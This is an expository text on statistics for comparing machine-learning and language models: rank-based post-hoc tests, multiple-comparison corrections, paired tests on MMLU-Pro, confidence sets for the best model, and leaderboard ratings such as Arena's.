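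Benavoli, Corani and Mangili (2016), in *Should We Really Use Post-Hoc Tests Based on Mean-Ranks?*, give an example, credited to an anonymous reviewer, of how the first row could arise in practice. A researcher compares a new method with an existing one and includes several weaker variants of the new method. On data sets where the new method wins, its variants also beat the existing method and rank between the two. Where the existing method wins, the variants rank below both. With three variants and 20 data sets, the new method would come out significantly better even if it won on only ten, because its average lead would be 1.5 ranks.

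Extra models can also hide a real difference. In a simulation by Benavoli and colleagues, model B is better than model A on about 86% of data sets. A sign test on 20 data sets detects the difference 94% of the time. If the comparison includes three much stronger models, the rank-based test detects it less than 5% of the time, even without a correction for multiple comparisons. The stronger models never rank between A and B, so the gap in average rank can't exceed 1. The test requires a gap of at least 0.98, so B would have to win on all 20 data sets.

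The problem is the standard error, whose formula assumes that every order of the models is equally likely on every data set. That is the null hypothesis of the Friedman test, and researchers normally run the post-hoc test only after rejecting it, so the formula relies on an assumption they have already rejected.

Benavoli and colleagues compared seven classifiers on 54 data sets to see how much this matters with real results. Naive Bayes and hidden naive Bayes differed significantly when tested alongside J48 and AODE (z = 3.06, with 2.64 needed), but not alongside J48 and its grafted version (z = 2.46). The difference was significant with seven of the ten possible pairs of companions from the other five classifiers. Whether a difference was significant depended on the companions for only four of the 21 pairs of classifiers, so the problem mostly affects borderline cases, where researchers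 most need a test.

### Comparing the two models directly

Benavoli and colleagues recommend replacing the rank-based post-hoc test with the sign test or the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, and then correcting for the number of pairs. Both tests use only the results of the two models being compared. For naive Bayes and hidden naive Bayes, the Wilcoxon test gives p = 0.0002 whichever other models are present.

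On Demšar's data, the direct test makes little difference. The Wilcoxon test comparing the original with the version with m tuned gives p ≈ 0.0085. That is significant if the researcher planned only the three comparisons with the original, but it is just above the 0.0083 needed to find a difference between any of the six pairs. The p-value also depends on how the researcher treats the two data sets on which these versions tied. Demšar splits such ties evenly between the models. Leaving them out, as many textbooks do, gives p ≈ 0.007, which is below 0.0083, so the choice of convention would determine whether a paper comparing all six pairs reported any significant difference.

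When two models are tested directly against each other, the p-value doesn't depend on the other models, but whether the difference counts as significant still can, because of the correction for multiple tests. *An Approach to Multiple Comparison Benchmark Evaluations that is Stable Under Manipulation* (Ismail-Fawaz, Dempster and colleagues, 2023) shows this for programs that classify time series, which are measurements taken over time. One of its examples compares five classifiers on 108 data sets: MultiROCKET, ROCKET, H-InceptionTime, InceptionTime and ResNet. The next table gives three of the ten pairs, with Holm's thresholds recalculated without ROCKET.

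| Pair (better model first) | Lead in accuracy, in points | Wins, ties, losses | Wilcoxon p-value | Threshold with all five | Threshold without ROCKET |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiROCKET, InceptionTime | 1.60 | 65, 9, 34 | 0.0008 | 0.0083 | 0.0167 |
| MultiROCKET, H-InceptionTime | 1.27 | 60, 12, 36 | 0.0149 | 0.0125 | 0.025 |
| H-InceptionTime, InceptionTime | 0.33 | 51, 21, 36 | 0.0489 | 0.0167 | 0.05 |

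With all five classifiers, only the first of these pairs differs significantly. Without ROCKET, all three do, although none of them includes ROCKET. Holm's threshold for a given p-value is stricter when more p-values are at least as large. ROCKET performs about the same as the two InceptionTime models, so including it adds two large p-values and makes the thresholds for these pairs stricter.

Ismail-Fawaz and colleagues also took four fixed classifiers and added every possible set of four others from a collection of 19. Across the 3,876 sets, there were four patterns of significant differences among the original classifiers. The most common pattern appeared in just under half of the sets.

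### Is the correction at fault?

Ismail-Fawaz and colleagues conclude that researchers should stop correcting for multiple comparisons in this setting. They argue that the same evidence about a pair of models should lead to the same conclusion in any two studies. They also argue that the correction can be abused, because a developer can get a result of "no significant difference" from the leading method by adding enough models to the comparison. They add that an honest correction would have to count every variant the developers tried and discarded, which they consider infeasible.

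Dropping the correction would bring back the false positives it prevents. With 24 classifiers, the number Ismail-Fawaz and colleagues drew on, there are 276 pairs, and about 14 of them would be significant at the 0.05 level even if all the classifiers were equally good. Adding models to make a difference non-significant misleads only readers who take "not significant" to mean "equal", and an equivalence test or an interval would expose the tactic. Discarded variants are a serious problem, but they distort uncorrected p-values just as much. A correction limits false positives across a set of claims, so its result should depend on the number of claims. Researchers shouldn't choose the set after seeing the p-values, and publishing the uncorrected p-values alongside the verdicts lets readers check how much the choice mattered.

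Ismail-Fawaz and colleagues propose an alternative, the Multiple Comparison Matrix, that follows that last suggestion. It is a grid with a cell for each pair of models. Each cell contains the average difference in score, the number of wins, ties and losses, and the uncorrected Wilcoxon p-value. Adding a model adds cells but leaves the existing ones unchanged. The models appear in order of average score instead of average rank, so adding a model doesn't change the order of the others either. However, Demšar's objection to averaging scores from unrelated data sets then applies, and a large gain on one data set can move a model up the list.

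They also suggest treating the p-value as a description of the results, not as evidence about new data. Developers often choose and tune their methods on the same public data sets they later use for the test, so these data sets are not a fresh sample. Changing the statistical test cannot remove this limitation of the experiment.

### Other remedies

Several recent proposals address a different weakness of ranks, which is that they ignore the size of a win. MARS multiplies each model's rank on a data set by a weight that depends on how close the model came to the best score, measured from the worst:

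weight = (best − worst) / (model's score − worst)

This takes the size of the differences into account, but a model's weight still depends on the best and worst scores in the whole set. Suppose the scores are 95, 94 and 93. The second model has a weight of 2/1 = 2, so its weighted rank is 4. If the worst model scores 30 instead of 93, the second model's weight is 65/64 and its weighted rank is about 2.03. The second model now looks almost twice as good, though its own score hasn't changed. Rajabinasab and colleagues tested the method on six artificial scenarios designed to show the weaknesses of ordinary ranks, so their tests don't show how often it would improve a real comparison.

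Wainer (2022), in *A Bayesian Bradley-Terry model to compare multiple ML algorithms*, estimates a strength for each model from its wins against the others, and adds a region of practical equivalence. The resulting probabilities show how uncertain the leading places are. But when every model is compared with every other on the same data sets, the standard Bradley–Terry model ranks them by total wins. This gives the same order as average ranks, so the other models can still affect which of two comes first.

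In *Statistical comparisons of time-series feature sets on classification tasks*, Henderson and Fulcher (2026) compared nine sets of features, the measurements that a classifier takes from a time series, separately on each of 124 problems. About 85% of the pairwise comparisons were ties, and the strongest set, tsfresh, won 29% of its comparisons. Henderson and Fulcher argue that average ranks would have imposed a false hierarchy on sets that mostly perform alike.

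### Rankings that no test can find

Rankings that involve no significance test can also depend on which other models are included. In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) ranked 15 language models on a set of history questions by their average rank on accuracy, speed and length of output. Claude 3 Opus was third and GPT-3.5 was fifth. Adding Llama 2, which was less accurate than all 15, moved GPT-3.5 ahead of Claude 3 Opus. Llama 2 was slower than GPT-3.5 but faster than Claude 3 Opus, so of the two, only Claude 3 Opus dropped a place on speed. Gordienko and colleagues found such reversals in 44 of the 57 subjects of the MMLU benchmark. Average ranks over just three measures change easily, so reversals would probably be less common in a comparison over dozens of data sets.

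They connect this to the economist Kenneth Arrow's 1950 theorem about combining voters' preferences. With three or more options, no method that always yields a consistent ranking from the voters' rankings can satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions. One condition is that the order of two options should not depend on a third. Average ranks violate it. Comparing models two at a time satisfies it, but the results may not form a ranking. When Gordienko and colleagues counted which model in each pair won on more of the three measures, they found cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects. In formal logic, for example, GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4.

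Cycles can also be statistically significant. Suppose three models are tested on 60 data sets. On 20 of them the order is A, B, C, on another 20 it is B, C, A, and on the last 20 it is C, A, B. A beats B on 40 data sets, B beats C on 40, and C beats A on 40. Each sign test gives p ≈ 0.013, which is significant even after a Bonferroni correction for three comparisons. Yet every model has an average rank of 2, so the Friedman statistic is zero and its p-value is 1. More data with the same pattern would not produce a best model.

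## Six language models on one benchmark: fifteen pairwise comparisons

With only 14 data sets, Demšar's follow-up test could not detect a difference between any two of the four versions of C4.5. Mandujano Reyes tested six language models on 1,497 questions, enough to detect differences between several pairs but not to show which model is best.

The questions come from MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to the MMLU exam benchmark, with up to ten answer choices per question. Mandujano Reyes drew about 12% of its 12,032 questions at random, keeping the proportions of its 14 subjects, and used the answers that MMLU-Pro's developers had published for each model. The models have six or seven billion parameters and date from 2023 or early 2024. They are far behind current ones, so the case is useful for its statistics and not as a guide to which model to use. Mandujano Reyes picked them because their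 scores are close.

| Model | Short name used below | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | Mistral base | 29.1% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | Mistral Instruct 2 | 27.8% |
| Yi-6B-Chat | Yi Chat | 27.1% |
| Qwen1.5-7B-Chat | Qwen Chat | 25.5% |
| Yi-6B | Yi base | 25.3% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 | Mistral Instruct 1 | 23.8% |

The two base models learned only to continue text, and the other four had further training as assistants.

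### Why matching the questions helps

The omnibus test in this case is an analysis of variance (ANOVA), which uses the scores themselves where the Friedman test uses ranks. Its null hypothesis is that all six models have the same accuracy on the whole population of questions. The test statistic, F, compares the spread of the six averages with the spread that chance alone would produce:

1. Write the accuracies as fractions and take their variance, which is about 0.000376.
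2. Multiply by the number of questions, 1,497, to get 0.563. An average over 1,497 answers has a variance 1,497 times smaller than a single answer does, so if the models were equally accurate, this number would be close to the chance variance of a single answer.
3. Divide by that chance variance.

The third step depends on whether the analysis matches the models' answers question by question. The six models average 26.4% accuracy, so a single answer has a variance of about 0.264 × 0.736, or 0.194. Dividing by this gives F = 2.90 and p = 0.013. But much of that variance comes from question difficulty, which all six models share and which matching removes, as in a paired comparison of two models. A question's subject accounts for about 5% of the variance, and the individual question for another 29%. Removing both leaves a variance of 0.1265, which gives F = 4.45 and p = 0.00048.

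The accuracies are the same in both calculations, but the p-value is 27 times smaller with matching. Without matching, a researcher would have needed about 2,300 questions to get the same precision. The Friedman test also matches by question and gives the same p-value, 0.00048.

Matching by subject alone hardly helps. Mandujano Reyes first used a model that allowed for differences in difficulty between subjects but not between questions, and F rose only from 2.90 to 3.07. A simple explanation is that subjects differ little in difficulty compared with the questions inside them, so removing subject differences removes little noise. Mandujano Reyes instead says that subject differences cancel out because every model answers questions in every subject, but the same reasoning would apply to questions, since every model also answers every question.

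### The fifteen pairs

The next table compares the six models in fifteen pairs. Each cell gives the row model's lead over the column model, in points, with the p-value of the paired test in brackets.

| | Mistral Instruct 2 | Yi Chat | Qwen Chat | Yi base | Mistral Instruct 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral base | 1.3 (0.30) | 2.0 (0.13) | 3.7 (0.009) | 3.8 (0.003) | 5.3 (<0.001) |
| Mistral Instruct 2 | | 0.7 (0.60) | 2.3 (0.08) | 2.5 (0.051) | 4.0 (0.001) |
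| Yi Chat | | | 1.7 (0.22) | 1.8 (0.11) | 3.3 (0.010) |
| Qwen Chat | | | | 0.1 (0.92) | 1.7 (0.21) |
| Yi base | | | | | 1.5 (0.24) |

Five of the fifteen p-values are below 0.05. Three remain significant after either a Bonferroni or a Holm correction: Mistral base is better than Mistral Instruct 1 and Yi base, and Mistral Instruct 2 is better than Mistral Instruct 1.

Pairing makes a large difference after correction for the fifteen comparisons. It lowers the standard error of a gap from about 1.6 points to 1.3, and by a rough calculation only the largest gap, 5.3 points, would remain significant after correction without it. Mandujano Reyes remarks that pairing barely changes the results, because unpaired tests also give five p-values below 0.05, but those p-values are uncorrected.

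Mistral base got 57 more questions right than Yi base and 55 more than Qwen Chat. Only the first gap is significant after correction, but this doesn't show that Yi base is worse than Qwen Chat, since those two models are only two questions apart (p = 0.92). The results differ partly because Mistral base and Qwen Chat disagree on more questions than Mistral base and Yi base do, which makes their gap noisier.

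### A verdict that depends on one question

The result for Mistral base and Yi base also depends on how the researcher estimates the noise. The fifteen paired tests use a separate standard error for each pair, from 1.13 points for the two Yi models, which often agree, to 1.40 for Mistral base and Qwen Chat. Mandujano Reyes also fitted a single mixed-effects model to all the answers. It treats the questions and subjects as random samples and uses the same standard error, 1.30 points, for every pair.

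For Mistral base and Yi base, the p-value rises from about 0.0027 to 0.0034. The Bonferroni cutoff is 0.05/15, or 0.0033, so the difference is no longer significant. If Mistral base had answered one more question correctly, the p-value would have been 0.0029 and the difference significant under both methods.

The choice of correction matters just as much. Holm's method compares the third-smallest p-value with 0.05/13, or 0.0038, so 0.0034 passes. The same comparison also passes Tukey's test, with a corrected p-value of 0.040. Tukey's test compares each gap with the largest gap likely to occur among six equal models. Mandujano Reyes cautions that the test is only approximate for this kind of model.

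Mandujano Reyes considers both ways of estimating the noise defensible. Separate standard errors have a slight advantage because they don't assume that every pair is equally noisy, and these pairs clearly aren't. But a researcher who chose between the methods after seeing that one gave 0.0027 and the other 0.0034 would be choosing whether the result counts as significant. "Borderline" describes the evidence more accurately than either "significant" or "not significant".

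### A small p-value and no clear winner

Mistral base has the highest score, but its lead over Mistral Instruct 2 is about 1.0 standard error (95% interval −1.2 to 3.9 points), and its lead over Yi Chat is about 1.5 standard errors (−0.6 to 4.6 points). Neither lead is significant, even without a correction for multiple comparisons.

SAS's *Multiple Comparisons*, part of the manual for a statistics program, recommends simultaneous intervals for this situation. They are wider than separate intervals, so that all fifteen contain the true gaps in about 95% of studies. They show which models differ and by how much, and according to the manual they make readers less likely to treat a non-significant gap as zero. With Tukey's method, each interval extends about 3.7 points either side of the observed gap, so the interval for Mistral base's lead over Mistral Instruct 2 runs from −2.4 to 5.0 points.

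*PerfArena* handles such cases in its ranking of language models by declaring "tied leaders", the models that no other model beats significantly. By that rule, four of the six models here are tied leaders: Mistral base, Mistral Instruct 2, Yi Chat and Qwen Chat, although Qwen Chat scored 3.7 points lower than Mistral base. The number of tied leaders depends on the method, and would be three without a correction and five with the mixed-effects model and a Bonferroni correction.

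The omnibus test rules out only one of the 4,683 possible orderings of six models, the one in which all six are tied. The three significant pairs reduce the number to 771. Of these, 150 have no ties, and Mistral base is first in 60 of them, while another model is first in the other 90. The orderings aren't equally probable, so these counts don't mean that Mistral base has a 40% chance of being the best.

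If the true gap between the top two is 1.3 points, a test on 1,497 questions detects it only about 18% of the time. A test on all 12,032 questions would detect it about 84% of the time as a single planned comparison, and about 50% of the time with a Bonferroni correction for fifteen comparisons. The answers to the other questions are public, so including them would have required no new runs.

### False positives among equal models

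To measure how many false positives pairwise tests produce, Mandujano Reyes simulated four models that were equally good by construction. Each answered the same 400 questions, and the experiment ran 2,000 times.

| Method | Runs with at least one false positive |
|---|---|
| Six pairwise tests, no correction | 19.2% |
| Six pairwise tests, Bonferroni correction | 4.2% |
| Omnibus test (ANOVA) | 5.2% |

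The usual formula for the family-wise error rate gives 1 − 0.95⁶, or 26%, for six tests without correction. The simulated rate is lower because the formula assumes independent tests, but pairs that share a model are correlated. If the sampled questions happen to suit model A, it looks better than B, C and D all at once. The average number of false positives is still 6 × 0.05 = 0.3 per run, but they are concentrated in fewer runs. Simulated runs with any false positive had about 1.6 on average, compared with about 1.1 for independent tests.

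Mandujano Reyes attributes the lower rate partly to the same questions being hard for the simulated models. But the rate would be lower even if the models answered different questions, because the gaps A − B and A − C both include the luck in A's score, which gives them a correlation of one half. The next table shows how much this matters as the number of models grows. Its last column comes from the distribution of the range of scores from equally good models, assuming a large test set and equal noise.

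| Equal models | Pairs | At least one false positive, if tests were independent | Allowing for shared models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 14% | 12% |
| 4 | 6 | 26% | 20% |
| 5 | 10 | 40% | 29% |
| 6 | 15 | 54% | 37% |
| 9 | 36 | 84% | 57% |

The independence formula therefore overestimates the chance of at least one false positive, and the overestimate grows with the number of models. Even so, with six equally good models, more than a third of studies would report a difference that doesn't exist.

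### Pairwise tests after an omnibus test

Mandujano Reyes recommends running an omnibus test first and then pairwise tests with a correction. A popular shortcut, known as Fisher's protected least significant difference, omits the correction. If the omnibus test is significant, the researcher compares the pairs at the ordinary 0.05 level. The reasoning is that if all the models are equal, the omnibus test stops the analysis 95% of the time, so false positives can occur in at most 5% of studies.

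This protection fails when some models are equal and others are not. SAS gives an example with ten groups, nine of them identical and one far from the rest. The omnibus test almost certainly rejects, as it should. The researcher then runs uncorrected tests on the 36 pairs among the nine identical groups, where any rejection is false. SAS puts the chance of at least one false positive at up to 84%, but it is about 57% after accounting for the groups that pairs share. For six groups, the University of Queensland's textbook chapter *Multiple Comparisons* cites a worst case of about 29%, which A. J. Hayter derived in 1986. This matches the row for five equal models in the table above, because the sixth model serves only to make the omnibus test significant.

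The shortcut does work with three models. If one of them differs from the other two, only one pair of equal models remains, and testing that pair at the 0.05 level has a 5% error rate.

*Why multiple hypothesis test corrections provide poor control of false positives* (2021) points out that the shortcut is also useless in any experiment with a positive control, a group the researcher already knows will differ. Comparisons of language models often include something similar, such as a much older or smaller model. If Mandujano Reyes had added a program that guesses at random and gets about 10% right, the omnibus p-value would have fallen from 0.00048 to below 10⁻⁵⁰, without any new information about the six models.

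An omnibus test isn't necessary before pairwise tests with a proper correction. The Holm, Bonferroni and Tukey methods limit false positives by themselves, and according to SAS, requiring a significant omnibus test first makes most such methods less powerful.

Some statisticians reject the correction altogether. Carmer and Walker (1985), in *Pairwise multiple comparisons of treatment means in agronomic research*, imagine a researcher comparing 15 crop varieties two at a time in 105 separate field trials, using 840 plots in total. If all the varieties were equal, at least one trial would almost certainly give a false positive. The researcher then repeats the study as a single experiment with all 15 varieties on only 60 plots. The chance of at least one false positive is now 78%, yet colleagues now demand a correction. Carmer and Walker object that nobody should be penalized for using a more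 efficient design.

They are right that the design shouldn't determine whether to correct. But someone who reports the significant pairs out of 105 separate trials has the same problem and should correct too. As with the versions of C4.5, the correction should depend on how many claims the researcher makes.

Carmer and Walker's argument about the consequences of errors is stronger. For trials of corn hybrids, they weigh false positives against missed differences and arrive at a significance level between 0.20 and 0.40, because choosing one of two equally good hybrids does little harm. The same applies to a company choosing between two equally accurate models at the same price. A strict correction guards against false claims of a difference, which matter more in a research paper than in a purchase.

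### Nine models without the individual answers

Paired tests need each model's answer to each question, but developers often publish only overall scores. Chandrahas had only overall scores when reanalysing nine models' MMLU results from Meta's 2024 report on its Llama 3 models, so the tests were unpaired. The scores range from 69.4% to 89.9% on 14,042 questions. The next table shows the three gaps between models next to each other in the ranking that were not significant after Holm's correction for all 36 pairs.

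| Neighbours in the ranking | Gap, in points | p-value before correction | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 8B | 1.3 | 0.017 | 0.065 |
| Llama 3 70B and Nemotron-4 340B | 1.0 | 0.025 | 0.065 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o | 0.8 | 0.029 | 0.065 |

The third column is a new calculation from the published scores. All three p-values are below 0.05 before correction. The other 33 pairs have much smaller p-values, so Holm's method in effect corrects only for these three. It multiplies the smallest by three, which gives about 0.05. (Chandrahas's slightly higher 0.065 comes from randomly reshuffling the answers.) A corrected p-value can't be lower than the one before it in the sequence, so the other two pairs get the same value. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's lead over GPT-4o fails the test because the gap between two much weaker models, which is tested earlier, narrowly fails.

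Chandrahas notes that three is an upper limit on the number of non-significant gaps, because a paired test would be more powerful. The true number is probably much lower. All three gaps would become significant if the correctness of two models' answers had a correlation of only 0.1, and the average correlation between models on MMLU-Pro was about 0.35. A paired analysis of MMLU might well find that all eight gaps are significant, and that the uncertainty came more from missing data than from the models being close.

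Statistical significance would not settle the ranking, though. Chandrahas points out that Meta's report doesn't make clear whether Meta measured every model the same way or copied some scores from other developers. If the procedures differed, a paired test could produce a tiny p-value for a gap caused by that difference.

### Overlapping intervals

Many leaderboards show a confidence interval around each model's score, and readers often treat two models as tied if their intervals overlap. *A "Significant" Shift in Statistical Interpretation in Ecology and Evolution*, a guide for authors and reviewers, lists this inference among common misreadings of confidence intervals. *Confidence limits, error bars and method comparison in molecular modeling. Part 2* reports several informal polls in which a large majority of scientists made this mistake.

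Suppose two models' scores each have a standard error of s. Their 95% intervals extend 1.96s on either side of the scores, so they stop overlapping when the gap exceeds 3.92s. Because the noise in two independent scores partly cancels, the standard error of the gap is √2 × s rather than 2s, and the gap is significant once it exceeds 1.96 × √2 × s, or 2.77s. Any gap between 2.77s and 3.92s is therefore significant even though the intervals overlap. When the intervals just touch, p is about 0.006.

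On shared questions the check is even less accurate, because the interval for a single score includes the variation in question difficulty, which cancels in the gap. With a correlation of r between the models' answers,

standard error of the gap = s × √(2 × (1 − r))

For r = 0.35, as on MMLU-Pro, the gap must exceed only about 2.2s. The next table shows the results of several rules for the fifteen MMLU-Pro pairs, using the standard error of 1.30 points for the matched comparisons.

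| Rule | Gap needed, in points | Pairs that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Matched test, no correction | 2.55 | 5 |
| Matched test, Tukey correction | 3.71 | 3 |
| Matched test, Bonferroni correction | 3.82 | 2 |
| Separate 95% intervals don't overlap | about 4.5 | 1 |

Someone who looked only at the separate intervals would conclude that just one of the fifteen pairs differs.

The overlap check is strict enough to act as a crude correction for multiple comparisons. For five or six models tested on separate sets of questions, it is, by coincidence, about as strict as Tukey's test, which requires a difference of 3.86s for five models and 4.03s for six. It is much too strict for two models and too lenient for twenty models on separate questions, where Tukey's test requires 5.01s.

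Current models show the same pattern in *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026), which tested nine models on 160 accounting tasks and scored each answer by the share of grading criteria it met. The models' separate intervals overlap for ten of the 36 pairs, but eight of those ten pairs differ significantly in paired tests corrected for the false discovery rate. Claude Fable 5 scored 56.4% (interval 52.7 to 60.2) and Muse Spark 1.1 scored 52.6% (49.0 to 56.3). These intervals overlap by more than 3 points, yet the 3.8-point lead is significant, with a corrected p-value between 0.01 and 0.05.

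That evidence is still fairly weak. The 160 tasks involve only ten fictional companies, 16 tasks each, and the tests treat the tasks as independent. If the models' relative performance varies from company to company, the correct p-values are larger, as with the related seconds of video in the mouse study.

LMArena, a public leaderboard based on people's votes between pairs of answers, uses separate intervals to give each model a range of possible ranks. A model's best possible rank is one more than the number of models whose intervals lie entirely above its own. Under this rule, Claude Fable 5, Muse Spark 1.1 or GPT-5.6 Sol could be first on the accounting scores, although Claude Fable 5 came out ahead of the other two in the paired tests. LMArena can't compare models question by question because its voters don't put one fixed set of questions to every model. An interval for the gap between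 two models' ratings would still be more informative than two separate intervals.

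## Naming the best model on a leaderboard

To show that model A is the best on a leaderboard, a researcher must show that it beats each rival, because the null hypothesis is that at least one rival is as good as A or better. Rejecting the hypothesis that all the models are equal takes much less, since one bad model is enough. *Evaluating Financial Tail Risk Forecasts* (Bauer, 2025) describes the Reality Check, a test Halbert White published in 2000 that compares one benchmark model with many alternatives. Its conclusion is between the other two in strength, since a rejection means only that at least one alternative is better than the benchmark.

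A researcher who picked model A before seeing the data needs no correction for the number of rivals, because a false claim would require rejecting the true null about a rival at least as good as A, which happens at most 5% of the time. Usually, though, A is whichever model scored highest, and the researcher then needs two-sided p-values, as when naming the better of two models. If the scores are about equally noisy, requiring a two-sided p-value below 0.05 against every rival keeps the chance of naming a false winner at 5% or less, however many models there are.

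### The luck in the top score

When several models are equally good, the one with the highest test score is there by luck. The next table shows the size of this effect when the models' errors are independent and equally large. The last two columns use two-sided tests at the 0.05 level with no correction.

| Equally good models | Top score above the true score, in standard errors | Gap between highest and lowest, in standard errors | Highest and lowest differ significantly | Top model significantly ahead of every rival |
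|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.1 | 5% | 5% |
| 5 | 1.16 | 2.3 | 29% | 0.4% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 3.1 | 63% | 0.1% |
| 20 | 1.87 | 3.7 | 92% | 0.03% |

Among ten equally good models, the top and bottom scores differ by 3.1 standard errors on average, which would give a p-value of about 0.03 in an ordinary test between those two models. But the top model almost never beats all nine others significantly, because luck has usually raised the runner-up's score too.

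Suppose ten models all have a true accuracy of 75% and each answers its own sample of 1,000 questions. The standard error is 1.4 points, so the top score is about 77.1% on average. If the models answer the same questions, an easy or hard sample tends to move all their scores together, and the top score exceeds 75% by less. With the correlation of 0.35 between models in Mandujano Reyes's MMLU-Pro data, the average excess falls from 1.54 to about 1.24 standard errors. This bias comes from choosing the highest score, so it exists even if nobody runs a significance test.

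Retesting on a fresh test set removes the bias that comes from picking the top score. The winner's luck on the first set doesn't carry over to new questions, so on average its second score equals its true accuracy. The other models need to be retested too, because the runner-up's first score was probably also too high. A researcher with only one test set can choose the winner on one half and measure its lead on the other, though the smaller sample makes the measurement noisier. The second set works only once, because testing ten more candidates on it and publishing the best brings the bias back.

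### Which models could be the best?

When no model clearly beats all the others, a researcher can work out which ones could still be the best. Here is a made-up example with six models, in which the standard error of the gap between any two is 1 point.

| Model | Score | Lead over the best other model (95% interval) | In the model confidence set? | Possible ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 72.0 | 0.6 (−1.6 to 2.8) | yes | 1–4 |
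| B | 71.4 | −0.6 (−2.8 to 1.6) | yes | 1–4 |
| C | 70.1 | −1.9 (−4.1 to 0.3) | yes | 1–5 |
| D | 69.5 | −2.5 (−4.7 to 0) | yes | 1–5 |
| E | 67.5 | −4.5 (−6.7 to 0) | no | 3–6 |
| F | 66.0 | −6.0 (−8.2 to 0) | no | 5–6 |

An omnibus test rejects the hypothesis that all the models perform equally well, with a p-value of about 4 × 10⁻¹⁰. But A leads B by only 0.6 standard errors, so this p-value does not help decide which of the two is better.

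The third column uses *multiple comparisons with the best*, a method that the statistician Jason Hsu developed in the 1980s. For each model, the researcher subtracts the highest score among the other models from that model's score, then adds and subtracts a margin, here 2.23 standard errors, to get an interval. If the interval lies entirely below zero, its upper end is set to zero and the model is ruled out as the best. If an interval lay entirely above zero, its lower end would be set to zero and the researcher could name that model as the best. The method guarantees that all six intervals are correct in at least 95% of studies. Here, A, B and C remain candidates.

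The *model confidence set*, which Hansen, Lunde and Nason introduced in 2011, starts with all the models and removes them one at a time. One version of it works as follows:

1. Test whether all six models are equal by comparing the largest gap, 6.0 standard errors, with 2.85, the gap that six equal models exceed 5% of the time. The test rejects equality, so remove the worst model, F.
2. Repeat with five models. The largest gap is 4.5 and the threshold is 2.73, so remove E.
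3. Repeat with four. The largest gap is 2.5 and the threshold is 2.57, so the test doesn't reject equality and the procedure stops.

The set therefore contains A, B, C and D. Hsu's method excludes D, but this set keeps it because its guarantee is stronger when several models tie for best. With enough data, the set contains all the tied models in at least 95% of studies. Hsu's method keeps each tied model with 95% probability, but the chance that it drops at least one of them may exceed 5%. *Throwing Vines at the Wall* (2025), which uses confidence sets to choose between statistical models, uses the weaker guarantee because the stronger one can produce needlessly large sets. Bauer notes that if there is a single best model, the chance that the set of Hansen and colleagues contains it approaches 100% as the data grow.

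If several models remain in the set, the data can't rule out any of them as the best. They may still differ in quality, since D's interval allows it to be 4.7 points behind the best. A small or noisy test set leaves nearly every model in the set, so a large set may be due more to the test data than to similarity among the models. If only one model remains, the researcher has good evidence that it is the best.

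The last column of the table gives confidence intervals for ranks. *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) describes how to build them from intervals for the gaps between pairs. As on LMArena, a model's possible ranks depend on how many models are clearly above and below it, but here those counts come from the intervals for the gaps. In the example, a gap counts as clear when it exceeds 2.85 standard errors, so all six rank intervals are correct together in at least 95% of studies. A researcher interested only in C's rank could use a smaller threshold of 2.51, which would narrow C's interval from 1–5 to 1–4.

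### A benchmark with a clear winner

The evidence does support a single best model in *TraceDance* (2026), a system that builds tests for AI agents from records of real use. It tested nine language models on 107 benchmarks. Claude Opus 4.8 passed 33.5% of the tests, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro came second with 29.3%. The lead of 4.2 points has a 95% interval from 1.7 to 6.6, which corresponds to a p-value of about 0.0008. The difference would remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for all 36 pairs, although the two models' separate intervals overlap by more than 5 points.

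The next four models have possible ranks between 2 and 5, and the last four between 6 and 9. The boundary between these two groups is less certain. The fifth model leads the sixth by 3.7 points with a p-value of about 0.008, which would not be significant after the same correction. The researchers also drew the boundary after seeing the scores.

*TraceDance* obtained its ranks by resampling the 107 benchmarks 5,000 times, and Claude Opus 4.8 came first in 99.9% of the resamples. This percentage differs from the probability that the model is the best, because resampling treats the observed lead as the true one, including any part of it that is due to luck. If two equally good models happen to score one standard error apart, the leader will come first in about 84% of resamples.

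Whether one model is clearly first can depend on the benchmark. *Anytime-Valid LLM Leaderboards via Benchmark-weighted and Block-Factorized e-Processes* (2026) computed rank intervals for mostly small language models on four benchmarks. One model was clearly first on MMLU-Pro and on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, but two models remained candidates for first place on each of the other two benchmarks. Unlike ordinary intervals, these remain valid when researchers check the ranking repeatedly as results arrive. *Sequential model confidence sets* (2024) extends Hansen and colleagues' model confidence set in the same way. Both methods suit leaderboards that are continually updated with new data.

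### How Chatbot Arena makes its ratings

The best-known leaderboard of that kind is Chatbot Arena, which started in 2023, later became LMArena and is now called Arena. Visitors type a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. A rating method called the Bradley–Terry model then gives each model a rating R, so that the chance of model i beating model j depends only on the difference between their ratings:

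P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_j − R_i)/400))

Arena's software finds the ratings that make the recorded votes most probable, counting a tie as half a win for each side. A lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one that the higher-rated model wins a vote. The leaders are usually much closer together. On 22 November 2026, Arena (2026) ranked Gemini 4 Carbon first with 1,527 points and Gemini 4 Argon second with 1,520. A 7-point lead means that people would prefer the first model's answer about 51% of the time. Having an 80% chance of detecting that preference would take roughly 19,000 direct votes between the two.

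Each rating has a 95% confidence interval. Arena used to compute these by resampling the votes and switched to a formula in July 2025, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026). At the same time, it began giving more weight to votes on models that appear less often, which made the intervals wider. In mid-November 2026, the top five were as follows:

| Rank | Developer | Rating | Votes | Possible ranks |
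|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Google | 1526 ± 10 | 4,273 | 1–3 |
| 2 | Google | 1522 ± 5 | 20,779 | 1–3 |
| 3 | Meta | 1511 ± 6 | 12,696 | 1–8 |
| 4 | Anthropic | 1507 ± 6 | 15,793 | 3–10 |
| 5 | Anthropic | 1504 ± 4 | 45,469 | 3–10 |

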